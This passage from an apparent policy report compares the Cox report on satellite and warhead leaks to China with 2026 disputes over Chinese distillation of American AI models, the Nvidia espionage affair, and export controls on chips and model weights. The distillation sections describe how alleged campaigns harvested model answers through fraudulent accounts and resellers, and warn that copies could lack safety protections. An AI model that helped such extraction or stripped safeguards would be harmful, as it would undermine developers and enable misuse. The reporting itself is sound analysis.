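American companies dominated satellite manufacturing before the transfer. Every count shows that their share fell afterwards, but the counts differ widely. Mowry's trade magazine column *Common Ground* (2000) counted new contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) used figures from the Satellite Industry Association, and Hoffner cites shares of manufacturing revenue from the Air Force study. *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, from the Aerospace Industries Association, a manufacturers' lobby, reports the steepest fall.

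| Measure of the American share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites (Mowry) | 75% in 1995–99 | 38% in January–July 2000 |
| Global market (Satellite Industry Association) | 75% | 45% in 2000 |
| Satellite manufacturing revenue (Hoffner) | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Commercial satellites (Aerospace Industries Association) | 73% | 27%, year not given |

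In the Air Force study, companies attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the controls. The State Department refused less than 1 percent of licence applications in that period, so most of the damage came from delays. The average agreement to provide technical assistance took more than three months to approve. The costs were hardest on smaller suppliers. The companies, which wanted looser rules, estimated these losses themselves. Hoffner puts the lost sales at about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 percent of its total revenue.

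The State Department, however, attributed the lost business partly to stronger competitors and to technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Hoffner adds that manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, at least three years after most orders, so some of the satellites behind the early decline were ordered under the old rules. The collapse of the dot-com boom also bankrupted large American customers such as Iridium and Globalstar. The biggest problem for the industry's case is that the American share of revenue was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, with the controls still in force.

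William Reinsch, who had defended the looser policy in 1998 as an under-secretary of commerce, described the market share as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), which is hard to reconcile with that recovery. But Hoffner's point about delayed revenue does not apply to Mowry's figures, which count orders, and orders fell within about a year of the transfer. The controls probably did reduce American makers' sales in the early 2000s, but they cannot account for the whole decline, and nobody has convincingly measured how much of it they caused.

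### Satellites without American parts

The State Department's munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also covered American components inside foreign satellites, so European manufacturers had a reason to stop buying those components. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, which a customer could launch on a cheap Chinese rocket without American approval. The first was launched in April 2005. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes European companies gradually removing American technology from products ranging from satellites to rocket motors. In a Commerce Department survey covering 2009 to 2012, 223 companies said the controls had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products.

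The most successful satellite marketed as ITAR-free contained American parts. According to Hoffner, State Department investigators found that several American suppliers had sold components for it without licences, and by 2013 the manufacturer had abandoned the line. The industry had nevertheless used it for a decade as its favourite argument in Washington against the controls.

Congress was slow to act on that argument. Bills to loosen the rules failed in 2000 and 2001, and so did a narrower attempt a few years later. The defence act for 2013 let the administration return most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department, and the change took effect in November 2014. The ban on sending them to China stayed, and Kevin Wolf, the official who oversaw the reform, said that keeping it had been one of the legal conditions for the reform.

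### The warhead designs

The second half of the affair was about ordinary espionage. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with design information on the W88, the most advanced American warhead, and technical information on five others. The Cox committee believed that Chinese intelligence had sent him, for reasons nobody has publicly explained. From the document and two days of testimony, the committee concluded that China had stolen information on seven warheads, including every one then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and had design information "on a par with our own."

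American intelligence agencies were more cautious. In April 1999 they agreed that China had obtained at least basic design information on several modern warheads, and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. They could not determine whether China had any blueprints, and they saw no new weapons deployed as a result. Spratt had voted for the report, but called the phrase about parity "a reach" and said the committee had not checked its witnesses' testimony with experts at the laboratories.

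Johnston and colleagues went further, finding no evidence in the published report that any Chinese weapon came from American designs, and no way to tell whether China had stolen information, read it in public sources or worked it out itself. They argued that stolen computer codes would not be enough to field a new warhead without test explosions, which China had stopped in 1996. They also listed plain mistakes in the report, including a claim that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds.

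Their assessment also has limits, since they worked from the declassified version and acknowledged that the missing evidence might be secret. Two of the five contributors had careers at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories the committee had criticized. Cox's office published a reply. But the intelligence agencies, which could see the secret evidence, also declined to confirm the committee's largest claims. China probably did obtain secret warhead information, and the committee probably overstated how much China obtained and how much the information helped.

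Congress reorganized the nuclear weapons complex before this dispute ended. A presidential advisory panel under the former senator Warren Rudman had recommended taking the weapons laboratories out of the Energy Department's ordinary chain of command, citing the department's long resistance to security measures. Congress followed that advice in the defence act of October 1999, which created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the department. The agency opened in March 2000 and still runs the weapons programme. The same act added further conditions to satellite export licences after the Cox report, whereas the original transfer had preceded it.

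The affair disrupted a small programme of cooperation on nuclear safety. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been working together since the mid-1990s on guarding nuclear material and verifying arms control. In February 1999, after the report's first conclusions became public, the Chinese side postponed the next round of work and later cancelled other activities. Johnston and colleagues found no sign that the exchanges had leaked secrets. This is the clearest case in the affair of a spying scandal disrupting safety work, though the work was voluntary cooperation rather than regulation, and Beijing, not Washington, suspended it.

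### The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee

Investigators seeking the source of the W88 leak had focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed him two days after *The New York Times* described the suspected theft. The FBI then searched his computers and found that he had moved a huge amount of secret weapons code onto an unclassified system, mostly in 1994 and 1995. This was a serious breach, but separate from the W88 leak.

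In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling restricted information but did not accuse him of giving anything to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. During that time the case weakened, and an FBI agent admitted giving the court incorrect testimony about Lee's conduct. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, the government dropped the other 58, and he went free. Judge James Parker, who had earlier refused him bail, apologized in court for the unfair way the government had held him and said that senior officials had embarrassed the whole country.

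Nobody has been convicted of passing the W88 information to China, but the collapse of the case did not reverse the satellite controls or the reorganization of the laboratories. Policies adopted after a theft of weights could also outlast the accusation against a particular suspect, and so could suspicion of foreign-born employees. Johnston and colleagues warned in 1999 that the Cox report had cast suspicion on Asian-born staff throughout American industry, and critics made the same complaint about the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022.

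### Satellites, warheads and model weights

The satellite industry resembles the AI industry in several ways. A rocket that launches satellites shares much of its technology with a ballistic missile, and a model that writes software can also help an intelligence agency break into networks. A few American companies lead the world in both industries, so Congress can change either one by regulating a handful of firms. Legislators can also demand documents and testimony about how a company behaved. The House had to create a committee to do this in 1998, but today it already has one on China.

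Loral and Hughes had handed over their advice themselves, so tighter licensing was an obvious response. An AI company that lost its weights to hackers would have exported nothing, and an export licence would not have stopped the thief. But the satellite law shows that Congress may tighten licensing even when it suits the problem poorly, provided the rule is familiar and a defence act is about to pass.

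The half of the report on warhead designs is a weaker parallel to a theft of model weights. The designs belonged to the government, which had kept them secret by law from the start and paid for the laboratories that held them. Congress could therefore respond by reorganizing the government's own institutions. Frontier models belong to private companies, and to put them under an agency like the National Nuclear Security Administration, the government would have to claim much more authority.

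A warhead design is also of little use without factories, materials and tests, so experts could dispute for years how much China had gained. Stolen weights are already a working model, so it would be harder to dispute that the thief could use them.

The AI industry also moves faster than the satellite industry. Satellites take years to build, so a satellite maker could fit a three-month wait for a licence into a project. The satellite industry was subject to the controls for more than fifteen years and recovered its market share. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a three-month wait might use up much of the period in which a model was worth exporting.

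## Two disclosures in 2026: copied AI models and the Nvidia affair

The Cox report is more than 25 years old. Two disclosures in 2026 show how Washington has reacted more recently when China seemed to have obtained American technology, although neither involved stolen weights. Starting in February, American AI companies and then the government accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. In late October, *The New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had been close to a businesswoman whom American intelligence officials regarded as a Chinese asset.

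The distillation accusations built up for more than six months and led mostly to warnings. Within five weeks of the Nvidia story, the Commerce Department had issued a new export rule and added seven companies to the Entity List, and congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence act.

### The distillation accusations

In February OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to the legal website Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) blamed three Chinese developers for more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just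 over 150,000 to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced the traffic through IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own systems. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

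Anthropic used these findings to argue for chip controls. Many people had taken the rapid progress of Chinese models as proof that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that much of this progress came from copying on a scale that itself requires advanced chips. It also warned that the copies would probably lack safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. It presented chip restrictions as part of the answer to both the threat to the American lead and the danger to people everywhere.

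Congress and the White House both responded in April. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, according to The Next Web (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). He promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work out best practices with them and explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Like Anthropic, he objected that distillers could strip out a model's security protections. He added that they could also undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking,"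 according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is a concern of the Trump administration more than of safety researchers.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusations groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry, according to SecurityWeek. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Newsday that China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as the start of a new round of technology controls, in which American officials and companies turned a technical dispute into a matter of policy because China's open models made them uneasy. A securitization theorist might describe it in a similar way, though the theory can apply even if the accusation is true.

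Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic dated the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. If Anthropic is right, the campaign began the day before Kratsios signed his memorandum and continued for six weeks after it. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had doubted in May that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

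Anthropic asked Congress to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about threats, close loopholes through which Chinese laboratories obtained advanced chips, and penalize the distillers. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports that music publishers were suing Anthropic for copying lyrics to train Claude, with one claim seeking more than $3 billion. Anthropic says its copying was fair use. A developer is much more open to charges of hypocrisy when it complains that someone trained on its outputs than when someone has stolen its files.

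The last major accusation came from the government's own security agencies on 8 September. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, so this wording is weaker than it may sound. The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. A few months earlier, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) had noted that the public record did not show how much any particular Chinese laboratory depended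 on it.

### Warnings took effect and penalties did not

By early December 2026, the government had put its warnings into effect but had adopted none of the penalties it had discussed for distillation.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information sharing and best practices, from the April memorandum | Administration policy, with no binding rules |
| Diplomatic warnings to other governments and a formal message to Beijing | Reportedly sent in April |
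| Defensive advice to AI companies, from the September advisory | Published, and voluntary |
| Sanctions under the Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee, not law |
| Entity List additions for distillation | Reportedly under consideration in July, with none apparent since |

According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies advised American companies to look harder for suspicious accounts and usage, share more intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected distillation, so that the copies would be less useful. These measures rely on the victims to defend themselves and do not directly penalize the accused companies.

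Even the Model Theft Act would not guarantee a penalty. It would give the administration 180 days to identify the companies responsible and require a public list of them. An existing committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security's analysis defends this discretion on the grounds that a president can bargain with a threat he has not yet carried out. That is a reasonable diplomatic argument for the bill, but TikTok's history shows that a president can decline to enforce a security law.

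Supporters of the Model Theft Act hoped to attach it to the annual defence act. Lawmakers circulated several China bills for that purpose in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) does not list the Model Theft Act among them.

The reasons for the delay were partly legal. Export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June, and antitrust law made American developers hesitant to share information about the attackers with each other. The Commerce Department did have the Entity List, but Freifeld reports that it held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged the company a national security risk. The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, two days before Anthropic's letter. Alibaba sued over the listing,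 according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

The government's most disruptive measure that month fell on Anthropic. On 12 June, two days after the company wrote to the senators, the Commerce Department restricted its newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could use them. Anthropic responded by disabling access to the models worldwide. The restrictions evidently did not last, since the government dropped the idea of limiting foreign access once Anthropic added guardrails. Still, a company that reports a foreign threat to its models may face restrictions itself.

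The distillation case met several conditions for securitization. Officials with authority had made the claim on the record, described a threat to American technological leadership and named the culprits, and a House committee had agreed without dissent. Yet no extraordinary measure followed. Birkland's theory of focusing events helps to explain why, because distillation happened over many months and the public learned of it gradually. Investors had already heard the accusation by the time of the Alibaba letter. Alibaba's American shares fell by about 2.7 percent on the day the letter became public, and one analyst expected little damage to the company's reputation.

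### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia had spent much of 2025 persuading the Trump administration to let it sell more to China. That December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Meanwhile, investigators at the Commerce Department suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was helping to get restricted chips to China. *The New York Times* later reported that the investigators had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

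| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | *The New York Times* reports that intelligence officials concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Jensen Huang |
| 3 November | Democrats win majorities in both chambers of the next Congress |
| 8 November | Jensen Huang acknowledges an affair with her, and Nvidia's board opens an investigation |
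| 12 November | He resigns |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department issues an interim rule on renting restricted chips remotely |
| 19 November | A House committee chairman releases chip licensing records |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang, and the Commerce Department puts Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List |
| 3 December | Jensen Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee, and its chairman agrees to put three chip bills in the defence act |

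The spying claim remains unproven, and accounts of it vary in strength. Lau and colleagues report that the officials concluded Alice Huang was an "asset," while KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that officials said only that she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. China has denied that she had ties to its intelligence services, and Reuters could not reach her for comment, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). Jensen Huang said he did not believe that she was an intelligence asset or that he had given her sensitive information.

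There is better evidence for the smuggling than for the spying, but not for Megaspeed's part in the smuggling. Jensen Huang told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who diverted them. He also said he had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China (Alabama Public Radio, *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang*, 2026), and blamed a supply chain too complicated for any company to police alone.

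Senators still treated the affair as a national security issue. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott opening the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized." Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put that security at risk for profit and why the government had let him. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on China, said that Nvidia's disregard for national security had endangered America's lead in AI. All three were speaking for institutions, to an audience already inclined to believe them.

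### The chip licences

The scandal soon grew beyond one man's relationship. On 7 November *The New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200 chips or assemble servers with them, including firms tied to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese military. Twelve days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the department's licensing records. By 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD to Chinese buyers.

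Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba is the company Anthropic accused in June. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said in November that it had halted H200 shipments to China. The numbers are therefore what the administration was willing to allow, not what China received. They were embarrassing mainly because officials had deliberately approved the licences, so they could not describe the exports as a crime against American export controls, as they could with smuggling.

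Once the records were public, legislators could blame two American organizations, Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and summon both. They criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting against Megaspeed sooner. House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours and the company's general counsel the next day, and said the two men had contradicted each other. Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness." In the distillation campaigns, Congress had no comparable American party to blame, because the accused were in China and the American companies had made the complaints.

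President Trump made the story bigger at home. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, but it reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Five Democratic senators demanded to know why the president had intervened. At the hearing on 3 December, Republicans also attacked Huang, even though their own president had just helped him get his job back.

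### The three chip bills reach the defence act

Three bills on chip exports were well advanced before these events. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that all three were set to go into the Senate's version of the defence act. The Chinese embassy objected that they would disrupt global supply chains. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

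Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. In November, Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported including chip restrictions. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that he gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang.

The agreement is not yet law. When Eastland reported on it, the negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills' chances are very good, but the text has to stay intact until the votes, and the president then has to sign it.

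### Did the affair cause the new controls?

The affair did not create the three bills, which their sponsors had introduced over the previous year, and it doesn't seem to have made them much harsher. Eastland's sources said that the bills changed very little in the final negotiations, and one change she describes made them more lenient. An earlier draft would have banned foreign makers of chipmaking equipment from servicing some of their machines in China, but the later version would allow this with American permission. Lau and colleagues describe an updated AI OVERWATCH Act that would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, while the version Eastland describes bans them for at least 18 months. If anger about Nvidia had shaped the text, one would expect the terms to have become stricter.

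The bills also match the offence only loosely, as Kingdon's account predicts. Location tracking would help against smuggling, and the AI OVERWATCH Act includes limits on renting chips remotely, but the controls on chipmaking equipment have no connection to Megaspeed.

But a finished proposal can still fail, as a very similar one had in 2025. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before anyone could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it, the White House backed that effort, and Congress removed the act from the defence package. Banks told the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign. The three chip bills in the July 2026 Senate draft could therefore still be removed by December. The risk was greatest in the final negotiations, when the administration usually asks for its last changes.

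Nvidia went into those negotiations without its usual influence. Jensen Huang, its most effective lobbyist, was out of his job for 11 days in November, and after he got it back he had to answer questions under oath. The company's position also shifted. An industry group to which Nvidia belongs had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but a few days before the hearing Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips. At the hearing, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies first. Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang did not recall the remark and said he did not know the bill's details.

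He had only partly changed his position. He told the same hearing that cutting ties with China would give it a large part of the world market. Companies under investigation also have a reason to sound cooperative.

There are other explanations for Nvidia's weakness. It had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to defend than in 2025. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, which gave the White House less reason to fight a ban on them. The election also came only five days after the first report, so the timing of later statements does not show which of the two events influenced them. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Republican members of Congress, having just lost both chambers, may have felt less need to defer to the president on chips even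 without the affair.

The affair probably removed opposition to policy that was already prepared. Without it, Congress might well have passed at least one of the bills, but Nvidia and the White House would have had a better chance of weakening or removing the rest. Trump's intervention may have mattered as much as the spying claim. Lau and colleagues write that it was the reinstatement that added momentum to the effort to attach the bills, so some legislators may have been reacting more to favouritism at home than to espionage.

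The Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule 18 days after the first report, so officials had probably been working on it already. Eastland adds that the department acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. If so, the affair may have moved some authority over chip exports away from Commerce, which had approved the licences. This is the kind of change in venue that Baumgartner and Jones would look for.

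The listing of Megaspeed is the strongest evidence that the affair had an effect. Government investigators had suspected the company for more than a year, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List until 25 days after the story broke. No published evidence from those 25 days proves that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the most obvious change was the publicity. The listing also came on the day Nvidia reinstated the man Trump had defended, when the administration had an interest in looking strict.

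### How far the two cases apply to stolen weights

Distillation is closer to a weight theft in substance. The alleged victims were the companies that hold the most valuable weights, the accused were their Chinese rivals, and the gain was some of the models' ability. A theft would avoid some weaknesses of the distillation case. Distillers obtained answers the companies were selling, even if they broke the terms to get them, whereas copying the weight files would plainly be a crime and would be a single event with a date.

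But some of the obstacles that slowed the response to distillation would remain. The administration was reluctant to upset Beijing even though its own officials had already judged DeepSeek a risk. If a theft became public during trade talks, the Commerce Department could hesitate again. The easiest step for the government would still be to advise companies to improve their defences.

The Nvidia affair is less like a theft in substance, since nobody has shown that any secret changed hands. But it shows that a single espionage story can speed up export controls within weeks, even when its central claim is unproven. Much of the attention, though, came from features that most thefts would lack. The story involved a famous executive, a personal scandal and an intervention by the president, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion of market value in the days after the resignation.

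A more important difference is that the Nvidia affair discredited the most powerful opponent of the policy that followed. Theft of weights from Anthropic or OpenAI would not discredit Nvidia. Anthropic has long supported chip controls, so a theft from it would add sympathy to its existing case for them. A theft would do more damage to a developer's influence over rules it might resist, such as mandatory security standards, particularly if investigators found that the developer had been careless. Nvidia would become the target again only if the thief turned out to be running the stolen model on smuggled chips, and the hearing has already put such smuggling on record.

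## Export controls as a response to stolen weights

Export controls cannot recall stolen weights, because whoever holds them can easily make copies that no American official can count. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials enforce them by tracking inventories with serial numbers. This method suits chips, which have serial numbers and come from a handful of factories, but not weights, which are just data.

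After a theft, export controls could still restrict the chips the thief needs to run copies of the model or train its successors, penalize whoever received the weights, and limit who may handle the next model's weights in the United States. The US government has done far more to control chips than weights. In November 2026, the Commerce Department removed the only category that listed weights as a controlled item.

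### How the law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

An exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the item. If they do, the exporter looks for it on a list of controlled items, where each category has its own number. The category and the destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An unlisted item may also need one if the exporter knows it is going to a restricted user, such as a Chinese military intelligence service. BIS then decides on the application, sometimes with a stated presumption that it will refuse.

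According to BIS, a committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a party to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A company accused of receiving stolen weights could therefore go on the list over one department's objection, and any one department could then keep it there.

A listing would probably hurt a Chinese AI company less than it hurt Huawei. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that companies headquartered in China already needed licences for advanced AI chips delivered anywhere in the world. A listing would add restrictions on more ordinary American goods and software.

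The regulations also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose, but an engineer on a work visa does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving an employee access to model weights is probably a release of technology. Selling ordinary customers access to the model is probably not a release, because they see only its answers.

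This part of export law best fits the questions Senators Grassley and Banks asked about Chinese nationals at Amazon. If weights were a controlled technology, laboratories would need licences before many of their foreign researchers could work with them. That might reduce the number of insiders who could steal a model, but it would not stop American insiders, who would need no licence, or hackers, who would ignore the requirement.

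The export regulations do not cover published technology and software. This exclusion protects the free circulation of information and lets developers release open-weight models worldwide, including in China, without a licence. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply if a thief posted a closed model's weights online, though by then nobody could enforce a licence requirement.

### The control on weights that Washington removed

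In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. People remember it mainly for its limits on chip exports, but it also created category 4E091, which covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, except open-weight models.

A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would presume against granting one for countries outside a short list of allies, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in a data centre built around American chips. The United States had used the same kind of foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker.

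The control never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that the administration should have submitted to Congress. BIS did not delete category 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule from the regulations until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), though many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the rescission.

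As of early December 2026, no category on the control list specifically covers model weights. Some narrower restrictions remain, such as a January 2026 rule on H200 chips that makes cloud companies promise not to transfer weights they train on those chips.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, as it did for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the letter or needed to. After a theft, BIS could issue a similar letter just as quickly.

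The June letter also gave a hint of the problems a strict control on weights would cause. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to exempt them and a group of trusted partners. He lifted the controls on 30 June.

The letter's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter relied on a provision about military intelligence users in particular countries, but applied to every foreign person worldwide. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. An order covering the weight files would avoid the remote-access problem, because sending someone the file transfers the whole model. BIS might still have to explain why the file counts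 as "technology," which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item.

A listed category would be a firmer basis, and it could also be used against people who deal with the thief. The regulations forbid anyone to trade in or use a controlled item that they know was exported illegally. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS could similarly warn cloud companies around the world about hosting a stolen model. But its case would be strongest if the weights were on the list when the thief took them, and they have not been listed since November.

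If Washington restored the export-control category for model weights after a theft, that would be good evidence that the theft had changed policy, because the same administration had just deleted it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, has already asked BIS for tighter controls on both chips and closed weights, in its 2025 comment *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A new category could at least keep the next model out of foreign data centres with weak defences. The Diffusion Rule had let some foreign data centres qualify for chips by meeting security conditions, but BIS abolished that scheme too.

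### What the new chip measures require

The November rule that deleted the control on weights also added a control on renting chips. Chinese companies had found they could avoid the ban on importing advanced chips by using them over the internet in data centres abroad.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will give a company from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number the chip processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

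The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later starts renting out more than this amount to Chinese customers needs its own authorization, and centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers from elsewhere who train or supply models for a Chinese company. If the data centre will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, provided someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

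The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

BIS may not have the authority for all of this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it regulate that service, but Congress did not pass the bill.

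The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three chip bills bound for the annual defence act, may fill part of that gap. The wording of all three could still change.

The bill began in December 2025 as a way for Congress to oversee chip exports to adversaries, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The version Eastland describes would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, but it seems to allow sales of the older H200.

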